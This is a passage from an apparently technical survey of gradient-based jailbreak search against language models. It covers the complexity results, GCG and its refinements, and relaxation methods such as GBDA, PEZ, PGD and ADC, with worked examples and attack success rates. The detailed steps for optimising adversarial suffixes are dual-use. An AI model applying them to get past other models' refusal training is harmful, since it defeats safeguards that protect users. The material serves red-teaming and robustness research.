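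A model can also be harder to jailbreak without having more local minima. If we add 2 to every loss in the toy table, the same three prompts are still local minima and a greedy search takes the same paths. But if an attack needs a loss below 0.5 to succeed, two of the three minima meet that threshold before the change and none does afterward. Stronger refusal training could have this effect on a real model.

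The team also tested a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a candidate with a higher loss, which can let the search escape a local minimum. On the Llama model, the success rate measured by a simple check for refusal phrases rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, or about one standard deviation. The success rate as judged by GPT-4o stayed within the margin of error. Adding more randomness lowered both rates. Either local minima were not the main obstacle, or accepting worse candidates was a poor way to escape them.

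A direct test would be more like the one Mądry and colleagues ran on image classifiers. It would run many searches from random prompts, continue each until no single substitution lowered the loss, and compare the final losses. If nearly all the local minima had similar losses, their number would hardly matter, as was the case for images.

### Encoding a logic problem as a loss

Experiments with particular search methods cannot show that a problem is hard for every possible method. To study that, complexity theorists look at how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if that number never exceeds some fixed power of the size, such as n³ for a problem of size n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those for which some method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.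 A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It consists of variables that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true) and a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. We can turn this clause into a loss:

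max(0, 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃)))

The inner bracket counts how many of the three parts are true. The loss is 0 if at least one part is true and 1 if none is, which happens only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. Adding up the losses of all the clauses gives the number of clauses the assignment violates, so the total is zero only if the assignment satisfies every clause. A method that always finds the lowest total would therefore solve 3-SAT. To make this a prompt search, we can give each variable one position in the prompt and allow only the tokens "yes" and "no" there.

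Such a loss can have local minima even with three variables. Take these four clauses:

- x₁ or x₂ or x₃
- not x₁ or x₂ or x₃
- x₁ or not x₂ or x₃
- x₁ or x₂ or not x₃

An assignment satisfies all the clauses if at least two variables are 1. If all three are 0, the assignment violates only the first clause, so the loss is 1. Changing any one variable to 1 satisfies the first clause but violates another, so the loss stays at 1. No single change improves the assignment, although changing two variables satisfies every clause.

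The same loss shows that a discrete problem can be hard even when its relaxation is convex. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring each variable to be 0 or 1. If the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, each term is the larger of zero and a linear expression, which is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Setting every variable to ½ then makes the count in each clause 1.5 and the total loss zero. This works for every formula, including those that no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies, so solving the relaxed problem gives the searcher no information.

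### Two theorems on worst-case hardness

Wang and colleagues used an encoding of this kind to prove that finding the best input for a language model is NP-hard, without assuming anything about the model's architecture. Their proof uses a small network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are the variables. For each clause, the network caps the sum of the three parts at 1, and its output f is minus the total over all clauses. If there are k clauses, some input gives f = −k exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. The sum of clause losses above is f + k, so the two formulations are equivalent. If the network's output then sets the score of one target token while all other tokens' scores stay constant, the problem becomes minimising a token-forcing loss.

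The lack of assumptions makes the theorem general but limits what it implies about real systems. It shows that no polynomial-time method works for every conceivable model unless P equals NP, but the hard cases may not include anything built like an actual language model, with attention and a vocabulary of tokens.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt, placed before a set of queries, can bring a transformer's average loss down to a given value α or less. The loss is minus the log-probability of the desired answer, and the prompt's length may not exceed a fixed polynomial in the length of the answers. The problem is NP-complete even with only one query and one answer, a case very similar to token forcing. The result also holds under greedy decoding, where the prompt must make the model output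 the answer exactly.

Their proof builds a transformer from a 3-SAT formula. The vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause, and the desired answer spells out the clauses in order. A variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the prompt, and as false if the token is absent or nearly so. An attention layer computes these shares by averaging over the text. The later layers then make each token of the answer probable only if the prompt satisfies the corresponding clause. The limit α is ln 2, the loss of an answer with probability ½. If the prompt violates a clause, the required token is not the most probable one, so its probability is below ½ and the loss is above the limit. (Assignments that make all the variables true or all of them false need a separate check, which is quick.)

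| | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | any architecture; the proof uses a small network with 0/1 inputs | a transformer that generates text token by token |
| Question | does some input bring the output down to a given value? | does some prompt of limited length bring the loss down to a given value? |
| Result | NP-hard | NP-complete, and finding the best prompt is NP-hard |

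Yu and colleagues point out that their result about the best prompt applies only to global optima, while most practical gradient methods find only local optima. An attacker usually needs only a prompt that is good enough, but the theorem still partly applies because deciding whether any prompt reaches a given loss is also NP-complete.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time method solves every case unless P equals NP, which is an open question. It does not mean that the hard cases need exponential time. To claim that, theorists used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

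The hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes the algorithm with which OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Leaving out constants and a polynomial factor, its running time is 2 raised to the power

n × log log n / √(log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with another algorithm. Both companies had a computer check a proof written in the language Lean.

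Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues used the Exponential Time Hypothesis in their proofs, so both theorems still hold. The new running time still grows far faster than any polynomial. But nobody can now combine the theorems with the hypothesis to argue that finding a prompt takes exponential time in the worst case.

The refutation does not give attackers a faster search either. With base-2 logarithms and no constants, the factor that multiplies n in the exponent is still about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's paper that the faster of its algorithm's two versions does nothing cleverer than try every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

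### Worst cases and typical models

Neither theorem implies that typical models are hard to attack. A family of problems can be NP-hard and still contain many easy members. For instance, if every clause of a 3-SAT formula includes x₁, setting x₁ to 1 satisfies the formula. The proofs need only some hard cases, which they construct by choosing the model's weights to represent a difficult formula. Refusal training is not designed to produce such weights, and nobody has shown that it does so by accident.

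The theorems also concern how the work grows as models, vocabularies and prompts get larger. For one fixed model and suffixes of at most 20 tokens, the number of prompts is finite and nothing grows. The 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes are too many to try, but that is because of their number rather than NP-hardness, which does not rule out a quick method for that particular model. The REINFORCE version of the substitution attack, for example, succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna, without any guarantee that it had found the best prompt for any of them.

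## Token gradients and greedy substitution

A searcher who has a model's weights can use the token gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the choice of token at one position, to roughly estimate the effect of every single-token substitution at once. A 20-token suffix for Llama 2 has 639,980 such substitutions, and testing them all would complete only one step of the search. GCG, the most widely used jailbreak search, combines the gradient estimate with exact evaluation of a small sample of substitutions.

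### From HotFlip to GCG

The method began as an attack on text classifiers. *HotFlip* (2017) applied it to classifiers that read text one character at a time, and gave examples in which changing a single character produced the wrong label. *OutFlip* (2021) describes a whole-word version. The searcher computes one gradient, uses it to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the classifier's loss, and makes the swap with the largest predicted rise. To preserve meaning, the new word must be similar to the old one and the same part of speech. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), HotFlip combines several swaps using beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions and extends each.

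*AutoPrompt* (2020) used gradients to study language models rather than to attack them, testing what BERT and RoBERTa, two early models, had learned about tasks such as recalling facts or judging the sentiment of a sentence. It searched for "trigger" tokens that made the right answer more likely when added to an input. It used the gradient to choose candidate replacements for a trigger token, then measured how probable the right answers became with each candidate on a separate batch of data, and kept the best one.

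In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied this two-stage search to models with refusal training. AutoPrompt works on one position at a time, whereas their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, tests swaps across the suffix at every step (a coordinate is one position in the suffix). It also drops HotFlip's requirement that the new word resemble the old one.

### One iteration of GCG

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix and repeats four steps, which Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, write out in full:

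1. Compute the gradient of the token-forcing loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the lowest gradient entries, which are those with the largest predicted fall in the loss.
3. Draw a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, each of which changes one token.
4. Compute the true loss of every suffix in the sample and keep the suffix with the lowest.

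Suppose the vocabulary is cat, dog, tea and rain, and the current suffix, "cat dog", has a loss of 2.0. The search shortlists two tokens for each position and samples three of the four resulting swaps.

| Swap | Predicted loss | What happens | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat → dog | 1.1 | sampled | 2.3 |
| cat → tea | 1.6 | sampled | 1.5 |
| cat → rain | 2.2 | not on the shortlist | – |
| dog → cat | 2.3 | not on the shortlist | – |
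| dog → tea | 0.9 | on the shortlist, not sampled | – |
| dog → rain | 1.5 | sampled | 1.8 |

The new suffix is "tea dog", with a loss of 1.5. The search never tests the swap with the best prediction, and the swap with the second-best prediction would have raised the loss. The search uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test, then selects one of them by its true loss.

A 20-token suffix with a shortlist of 256 tokens for each position has 5,120 shortlisted swaps. The original version of GCG tests 512 of these per step, which makes 256,000 loss evaluations over 500 steps for a single request. To find one suffix for many requests, a searcher adds up their losses and uses the gradient of the sum.

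As Li and colleagues describe GCG, it replaces the current suffix with the best sampled swap, even if that swap has a higher loss. GCG is therefore not strictly greedy, and it can move away from a local minimum. It can also move straight back, because it keeps no record of the suffixes it has already evaluated. In a small test, about 6% of the suffixes it evaluated were repeats.

### The best token for a linearised loss

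The estimate in the first step comes from the linear approximation introduced at the beginning. Let v be the embedding of the current token at some position, eᵢ the embedding of a candidate token i, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to v. Replacing the current token with i moves the embedding by eᵢ − v, so

predicted change in loss = g · (eᵢ − v) = g · eᵢ − g · v

By the chain rule, g · eᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to token i's entry in the one-hot vector. Computing g therefore takes only one backward pass, which works back through the network from the loss to the inputs. Multiplying g by all the embeddings then gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The last term, g · v, differs between positions but is the same for every candidate at a given position, so it does not affect GCG's rankings, which compare tokens only within a position.

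Wang and colleagues prove that the top-ranked token is the best choice at its position for the linearised loss. In one-hot form, replacing the current token with token i subtracts 1 from the current token's entry and adds 1 to entry i. If h is the gradient at that position, the predicted change in loss is hᵢ minus h's entry for the current token. The subtracted term is the same for every candidate, so the token with the lowest hᵢ has the lowest predicted loss.

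The fast gradient sign method has the same property for images. Restricting the search to whole tokens does not worsen the optimum of the linearised problem. The predicted change for a mixture of tokens is a weighted average of the predictions for its components, so no mixture can beat the best single token. The linear approximation is unreliable because swapping one token for another is a large step.

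This also explains why GCG changes so little at a time. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel at once. Solving the linearised problem for a suffix would likewise replace all 20 tokens in one step, because each position contributes its own term to the sum. But the errors from 20 large changes would accumulate, and the estimate doesn't account for how the new tokens would affect one another.

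The proposition applies only to the ranking. GCG picks the best swap from a random sample, so the swap it makes may not be the best one available, even at a single position.

### When the estimate picks the wrong token

The estimate can fail even if the loss is convex. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number x and the loss is

f(x) = 2 − 2x + x²

The current token is at 0, where the loss is 2 and the gradient is −2. The two other tokens are at 1 and 3.

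| Candidate | Predicted loss | True loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 3 | −4 | 5 | 9 |

The gradient estimate is lowest for the token at 3, but switching to that token gives a higher loss than making no change. The best choice is the token at 1, which minimises f over all real numbers. The gradient gives the right direction, since the loss falls to the right of 0, but the loss rises again after 1. The estimate's error is exactly x², so it grows quickly with distance from 0. A convex function never falls below its tangent line, so for a convex loss the estimate is always either exact or too low.

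A token search cannot avoid the problem by taking shorter steps, as ordinary gradient descent would, because its smallest possible step is the distance to the nearest token.

Exact evaluation solves the problem if the shortlist contains both tokens and the search tests both. If the search instead always moved to the top-ranked token, it would go to 3. The gradient there is 4, which predicts a loss of −7 for the token at 0 and −3 for the token at 1, so the search would return to 0. It would keep alternating between 0 and 3 and never try the best token, which lies between them.

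### Does the gradient rank tokens better than chance?

Wang and colleagues measured how reliable the ranking is in real models using the exhaustive test mentioned earlier, which tries every token at four random suffix positions in each of 20 prompts. They ranked the tokens by true loss, then compared that order with the one predicted from the gradient and with a random order.

Their measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the two lists at every depth d. If A_d and B_d are the first d tokens in each list, the score is

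Σ w_d × (number of tokens in both A_d and B_d) / d

The weights w_d add up to 1 and usually favour the top of the list. Identical lists score 1. The table shows the results, along with success rates from a separate experiment. In that experiment, Wang and colleagues ran GCG on 200 requests and compared it with a search that tests random substitutions and keeps the best, using 500 steps of each method.

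| Model | Overlap, gradient order | Overlap, random order | Success, GCG | Success, random substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 | 44.5% | 33.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 | 53.5% | 28.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.503 | 0.498 | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.507 | 0.50 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

They cite earlier work that found overlaps above 0.90 for attacks on image classifiers. They conclude that token gradients are only marginally better than random selection, and note that computing the gradient makes each step take 85% longer.

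The overlap scores are a poor test of GCG, however, because it only needs shortlists in which good swaps are more common than in the whole vocabulary, not a correct order for every token. Two random orders of 32,000 tokens share, on average, a fraction d/32,000 of their first d tokens. This fraction is close to zero near the top of the lists, so a random order can score 0.50 only if all depths count about equally. The first 256 depths, a typical GCG shortlist, then account for 0.8% of the weight.

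If the gradient ranked the best 256 tokens first, in the right order, and the other 31,744 at random, GCG would have a perfect shortlist, but with equal weights the overlap would be only about 0.535. With Llama 3's larger vocabulary it would be about 0.511, below the 0.517 that Wang and colleagues measured. A shortlist that scores close to 0.50 could therefore be anything from useless to excellent.

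The success rates are better evidence because they test the gradient as GCG uses it. On Llama 2, where the overlap was barely above chance, GCG succeeded almost twice as often as random substitution in the same number of steps. On Llama 3 its lead was smaller, and the other two models were too easy to jailbreak for a useful comparison. The gradient improves the choice of candidates, but the extra time also matters, and gradient-free search can match GCG at equal compute.

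### Penalising long jumps

Li and colleagues ran a search with a one-token suffix and, every ten steps, compared the gradient's predicted order of the 64 shortlisted tokens with their true order. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so the gradient was almost no help in picking the best shortlisted token.

The shortlist can still be useful despite this. All 64 tokens are on it because their predictions were good, and within such a narrow range the errors in the estimate can easily be larger than the differences between tokens. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who is the best player in a professional basketball team, though it strongly affects who gets into one. The low figure helps explain why GCG has to test so many candidates.

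Li and colleagues blame the distance between embeddings and add a penalty for it:

score(i) = g · eᵢ + λ × (distance from v to eᵢ)

In the example with tokens at 1 and 3, any λ above 2 puts the better token first. In the real search, the penalty raised the agreement from 0.044 to 0.285. Li and colleagues' version, Faster-GCG, also samples more often from the top of each shortlist and records the suffixes it has tested so that it never repeats one. They compared it with GCG on Llama 2 7B at two budgets.

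| Method | Loss evaluations per request | Final loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32,000 | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| GCG | 256,000 | 0.247 | 65.5% |
| Faster-GCG | 32,000 | 0.268 | 66.0% |
| Faster-GCG | 256,000 | 0.244 | 67.2% |

Success is the average of graded scores from two judges, counting only the best of the ten lowest-loss suffixes for each request. Faster-GCG did about as well as GCG while using an eighth of the evaluations. With the full budget, the two methods were nearly equal, as expected if Faster-GCG's repairs mainly compensate for a poor estimate, because GCG can also compensate by testing more candidates.

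The record of tested suffixes was essential. With only the other two changes, the success rate was 42.2%, well below that of plain GCG, probably because a search that concentrates on the top of the shortlist keeps returning to the same few suffixes, like the search that alternates between 0 and 3. GCG's uniform sampling wastes evaluations on weak candidates but makes such loops less likely.

Token gradients still work on some recent models. In the same study, GCG scored 77.9% at the smaller budget against Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model released in February 2026. When the model reasoned before it answered, the figure fell to 30.5%. The search then had a different target and ended with a higher loss, so part of the fall may reflect a harder optimisation problem rather than better judgement by the model.

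### Direction before step size

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, trace the same weakness to the dot product. The predicted fall in the loss is the product of three numbers:

−g · (eᵢ − v) = |g| × |eᵢ − v| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the move and the direction of steepest descent. A token can therefore rank highly because it is far away, even if it lies in a mediocre direction. TAO-Attack separates the two factors. It first shortlists the tokens with the highest cosine, then samples from that shortlist with a preference for larger predicted falls. As in GCG, the true loss decides which swap the search makes.

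A two-dimensional example shows the difference. The current token is at (0, 0) and the gradient there is (−1, 0), so the loss falls fastest to the right. Token A is at (3, 4) and token B is at (2, 0).

| Token | Predicted change | Distance | Cosine | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 5 | 0.6 | +0.125 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 |

The true changes are for the convex loss −x + (x² + y²)/8. GCG ranks A first, while TAO-Attack ranks B first. A distance penalty with λ above ⅓ would also rank B first.

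The two repairs are not equivalent, though, because ranking by direction removes sideways jumps but does not prevent overshooting. In the one-dimensional example, the tokens at 1 and 3 lie in the same direction, so both have a cosine of 1. TAO-Attack would shortlist both and then favour the one at 3, because its predicted fall is larger.

In an ablation by Xu and colleagues, the new selection rule raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of iterations from 702 to 620. Changing only how GCG samples from its shortlist left the rate at 55%, so the improvement did not come from the sampling. All the success rates in this comparison are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test set had only about 20 requests and that the gain amounts to two of them. Most of the full method's improvement came from a different loss.

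Li and colleagues later retested the complete TAO-Attack under the same conditions as GCG. It averaged 66.7% against GCG's 65.8% across five models on one benchmark, and 58.5% against 53.4% across four models on another. On Llama 3.1 8B, it did worse than GCG on the first benchmark and better on the second. Both average gains are far smaller than those in the original paper, where TAO-Attack scored 100% on Llama 2 and GCG scored 54%. The true advantage is uncertain because the two papers used different judges, budgets and starting suffixes, and Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

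### Predicting the gradient

If the gradient is only a coarse filter, a cheaper approximation might do the same job. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace the backward pass with a linear formula. When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer uses as its input. The formula predicts the gradient from a hidden state as

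predicted gradient = A × hidden state + b

Before the attack, the searcher fits the matrix A and the vector b by linear regression on suffixes from earlier GCG runs, for which the true gradient is known. The searcher then uses the predicted gradient to produce the shortlists and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

With 25 search steps per request, the two versions succeeded about equally often.

| Model and benchmark | GCG, true gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
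|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B, JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% |

All the differences are within the margin of error, and the predicted gradient made the attack 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Ciosek and colleagues explain that the prediction need not be exact as long as it puts enough useful replacements on the shortlists.

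A related experiment that changed the embeddings directly suggests that a closer approximation to the gradient can be less effective. On HarmBench requests to Qwen 2.5 3B, a formula fitted to a different benchmark matched the true gradient less closely than one fitted to HarmBench, but it succeeded more often (20.7% of cases versus 12.6%). The true gradient succeeded in only 6.1%. The attack took a single step of fixed length, so the best local direction was not necessarily the best direction for the whole step.

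Ciosek and colleagues' comparison lacks a control that runs GCG with random shortlists and exact evaluation. They also tried suffixes made of random tokens, which did much worse, but those involved no search. Their results therefore show that predicted gradients are about as good as true ones. The case that either is better than random proposals still depends on comparisons such as Wang and colleagues'.

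The method also needs an initial fit, which for HarmBench used 16,640 suffixes, each with its true gradient. A new model or objective may require a new fit, so prediction is worthwhile only for someone who attacks the same model many times, such as a developer running large safety tests.

### Optimisers written by AI agents

People made all these repairs after noticing weaknesses in GCG. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could design better optimisers on their own. In one experiment, the optimiser had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens, a task unrelated to harmful requests. Because the random target has no meaning for a search to exploit, the final loss depends mainly on the quality of the optimiser.

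The agents could read the code and results of 33 published attacks, write a new optimiser, run it with a fixed amount of computation and revise it based on the result. For comparison, the researchers took the 25 best published methods and tuned the settings of each with Optuna, a standard tuning program, using 100 trials per method. The table gives the average loss on Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Optimiser | Targets used in development | New targets |
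|---|---|---|
| Best published method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Best published method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Best by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

The two best agents reached about a tenth of the tuned methods' loss on new targets. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than the tuned methods, and GLM-5.1 did worse.

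Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 on the development targets when it started with the full library, and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. The agent's best optimiser builds on a relaxation, not greedy substitution, and the largest early drop in the loss came when the agent switched to that approach from a variant of GCG.

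The agents rarely had new ideas, and most of those were ways to escape local minima. In one, the optimiser runs several searches and randomly replaces some of a search's tokens when that search has gone too long without improving. A later version first returns the search to its best point so far. Both ideas came after the record-setting optimiser, and neither improved on it, with best losses of 0.37 and 0.90. The agent tried them once tuning had stopped helping, which fits the view that local minima are an obstacle, but the results do not show that they were the main one.

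The task also had a much simpler solution. Fifteen tokens are enough to write out the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them. Only GPT-5.5 found this, within eight attempts, when it proposed starting the search from a suffix that already contained the target. The loss on new targets was 0.04, lower than for any other optimiser in the table. The researchers left this result out of the main comparison and told the agent not to pursue the approach, because they wanted better optimisers rather than a better starting point.

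A search that swaps one token at a time would have trouble finding the same solution. An instruction to repeat does little until the target tokens are in place, and those tokens may do little without the instruction. Most of the swaps along the way might therefore bring no improvement, and the gradient would give no reason to make them, because it estimates the effect of one swap with all the other tokens held fixed.

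## Continuous relaxations and homotopy

A relaxation lets each position in the prompt hold a blend of tokens, so gradient descent can adjust all the positions slightly at each step instead of swapping one whole token at a time. The searcher must eventually convert the blends back into real tokens, because a user can only type text, and this conversion can undo much of the progress.

### From tokens to mixtures

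In a vocabulary of a, b and c, the three one-hot vectors are the corners of a triangle. The other points of the triangle are mixtures of them, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The probability simplex is the set of all vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. For Llama 2, each position has a simplex with 32,000 corners, so a 20-token suffix becomes 640,000 adjustable weights.

A model can process a mixture because its first step only multiplies the input by the embedding matrix. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write the embedding of a mixture π as

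e(π) = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + π_V e_V

where V is the size of the vocabulary. If one weight is 1, the result is that token's ordinary embedding, so the relaxed loss equals the real loss at every corner. Between the corners, it changes smoothly with the weights.

A searcher can also drop the weights and adjust the vector directly, as in a soft prompt. The vector is then no longer limited to weighted averages of token embeddings, so it can reach a loss at least as low, but it may end up further from any real token.

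To round a mixture π, the searcher usually picks the token with the largest weight. That token's corner is also the nearest to π, because the squared distance from π to corner k is |π|² − 2πₖ + 1, which is smallest when πₖ is largest. For a free vector, the searcher picks the token with the nearest embedding.

### Where the rounding gap comes from

The rounding gap is the rise in loss when a relaxed solution is converted to real tokens. Its size depends on how the searcher scores a mixture. In the toy loss table with nine prompts, bb has the lowest loss, 0.2. If the searcher scores mixtures by expected loss, a prompt with both positions half a and half b scores 1.30. This is the average of 1.5, the expected loss with a first, and 1.1, the expected loss with b first, when the second position stays mixed. An average is never below its smallest term, so choosing b for the first position cannot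 raise the loss. With b first, b is also the best second token, and choosing it lowers the loss to 0.2.

The same argument turns any mixture into a real prompt that is at least as good, so some real prompt always achieves the lowest relaxed loss. But the positions have to be settled one at a time. For example, if the first position is 60% a and 40% b, and the second is 45% a and 55% b, the expected loss is 1.33. Taking the largest weight at both positions at once gives ab, which has a loss of 2.0.

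In practice, searchers score a mixture by running the model once on the averaged embeddings, and the resulting loss can differ from the mixture's expected loss. Suppose two tokens have embeddings 0 and 2, and the loss at embedding x is (x − 1)². Each token has a loss of 1, so every mixture has an expected loss of 1. But the even mixture has the embedding 1, where the loss is 0. Gradient descent finds this minimum easily because the loss is convex, but rounding to either token raises the loss back to 1.

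The same can happen in the toy table. If both positions are half b and half c, the expected loss is 1.225, but a model that receives the averaged embeddings might give a loss of 0.05, lower than for any of the nine prompts. Rounding would raise the loss to 0.2 at best and 2.2 at worst. Such averages never appear in training, so neither ordinary nor refusal training directly shapes the model's replies to them.

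*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) measures, on a harmless task, how much accuracy is lost when prompts are restricted to real tokens. The researchers searched for prompts that would help GPT-2 Large tell positive from negative film reviews. The model's accuracy was 80.8% with a bare template, 88.3% with the best method for finding real tokens and 93.4% with a soft prompt. Part of the gap between the last two figures may come from weaker search over tokens, since the two prompts were found by separate searches.

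### Gumbel-softmax sampling

GBDA, the method of Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, keeps a score θⱼ for each token at each position. At every step, it draws a random mixture:

πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

The g's are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the highest noisy score is then the same as drawing token j with probability proportional to exp(θⱼ). Lowering the temperature T brings the mixture closer to that one token. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1, and 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 0.2.

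At a low temperature, the samples are almost real prompts, so the relaxed objective is close to the expected loss. But the gradient becomes less useful, because the derivative of a weight with respect to its own score, π(1 − π)/T, is close to zero unless two tokens are nearly tied.

A low temperature also sharpens the samples but not the scores behind them. If all the scores are equal, each sample is nearly a single token, but the token varies from sample to sample. Some sampled prompts can therefore fail even when the relaxed loss is low, so GBDA draws several at the end and tests them.

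GBDA worked well on text classifiers, cutting one BERT model's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%. But it nearly always failed on chat models with refusal training in tests by Carlini and colleagues.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, had more success with the same kind of sampling. They lower the temperature during the search, and in some runs use a margin loss like Carlini and Wagner's, because a clear lead for the target token might remain after rounding. They report a 33-fold speedup over GCG and higher success rates, although larger models were harder to attack with their small computing budget. The falling temperature probably doesn't fully explain these results, because GBDA still did poorly with it in an earlier comparison, described below.

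### Rounding before every gradient

Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, keeps a free vector at each prompt position. At each step, it rounds these vectors to their nearest tokens, computes the loss and its gradient only at the rounded vectors, and applies the gradient to the unrounded ones.

The example from the previous section, with tokens at 0, 1 and 3 and the loss 2 − 2x + x², shows why the unrounded vector matters. The search starts at 0, where the gradient is −2, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient at the nearest token. That token is 0 for the first three steps, so the vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. At 0.6, the nearest token is 1, where the gradient is zero, so the search stops at the best token. A method that kept only the rounded result would round 0.2 back to 0 after every step and make no progress. Wen and colleagues describe this kind of stagnation in earlier methods.

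PEZ avoids the rounding gap because it evaluates only real tokens. But it uses the gradient at one token to choose another, the same estimate that often misleads greedy substitution. It also doesn't check the candidates' true losses before moving. Cakar and colleagues found it underperformed for jailbreaks. Researchers still try it for other purposes, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explores both PEZ and free soft suffixes as alternatives to GCG.

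### Projected gradient descent on the simplex

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard image attack to token weights. After each gradient step, the new weights may be negative or fail to add up to 1, so the method moves them to the nearest point of the simplex by subtracting the same number from every weight and setting any negative results to zero. For example, if a step produces (0.9, 0.4, 0), subtracting 0.15 gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). This projection tends to remove unlikely tokens completely, whereas a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

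A second projection limits how mixed the weights can be, as measured by the Gini index:

S = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_V²)

A single token has S = 0, and an even mixture of n tokens has S = 1 − 1/n. The mixture (0.75, 0.25, 0) has S = 0.375. If the limit on S is 0.32, the projection moves the weights away from the even mixture to (0.8, 0.2, 0). After both projections, the method rounds the mixture, computes the true loss of the resulting prompt and keeps the best prompt found so far. It uses the relaxed loss only to guide the search.

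With 60 seconds per request on Vicuna 7B, the method succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. Geisler and colleagues had tuned GBDA both with and without a falling temperature, and they attribute most of the improvement over it to working directly on the simplex. The limit on mixing contributed little, lowering the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01.

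In one example, the search narrowed each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. It could still take many steps to find a better real prompt, and the team concludes that effective real prompts are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

Geisler and colleagues retested their method in 2025 for their REINFORCE paper, using a judge instead of phrase matching. With a fixed target, the method did better than GCG on Llama 3 8B, worse on Llama 2 7B and about the same on Vicuna. In the REINFORCE version, they sample replies to the rounded prompt but compute the gradient at the mixture, so the judge never scores a reply that only a mixture could produce.

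### Gradual sparsification

A strict limit on mixing from the start makes the search nearly as hard as the discrete problem, while a late one leaves a large gap. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, tie the limit to the search's progress. Their method, ADC, starts from dense random mixtures. After each step, it keeps only the S largest weights at each position and rescales them to add up to 1, where

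S = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong)

With 11 wrong tokens, S is about 60,000, which is more than Llama 2's vocabulary, so it doesn't limit how many tokens each position can keep. With three wrong tokens, S is about 20. With none, it is 1, so each position keeps a single token and the result is a real prompt. When S is not a whole number, some positions keep one more token than others so that the average is S. For example, if S is 1.2 and the suffix has 20 positions, four keep two tokens and the other sixteen keep one.

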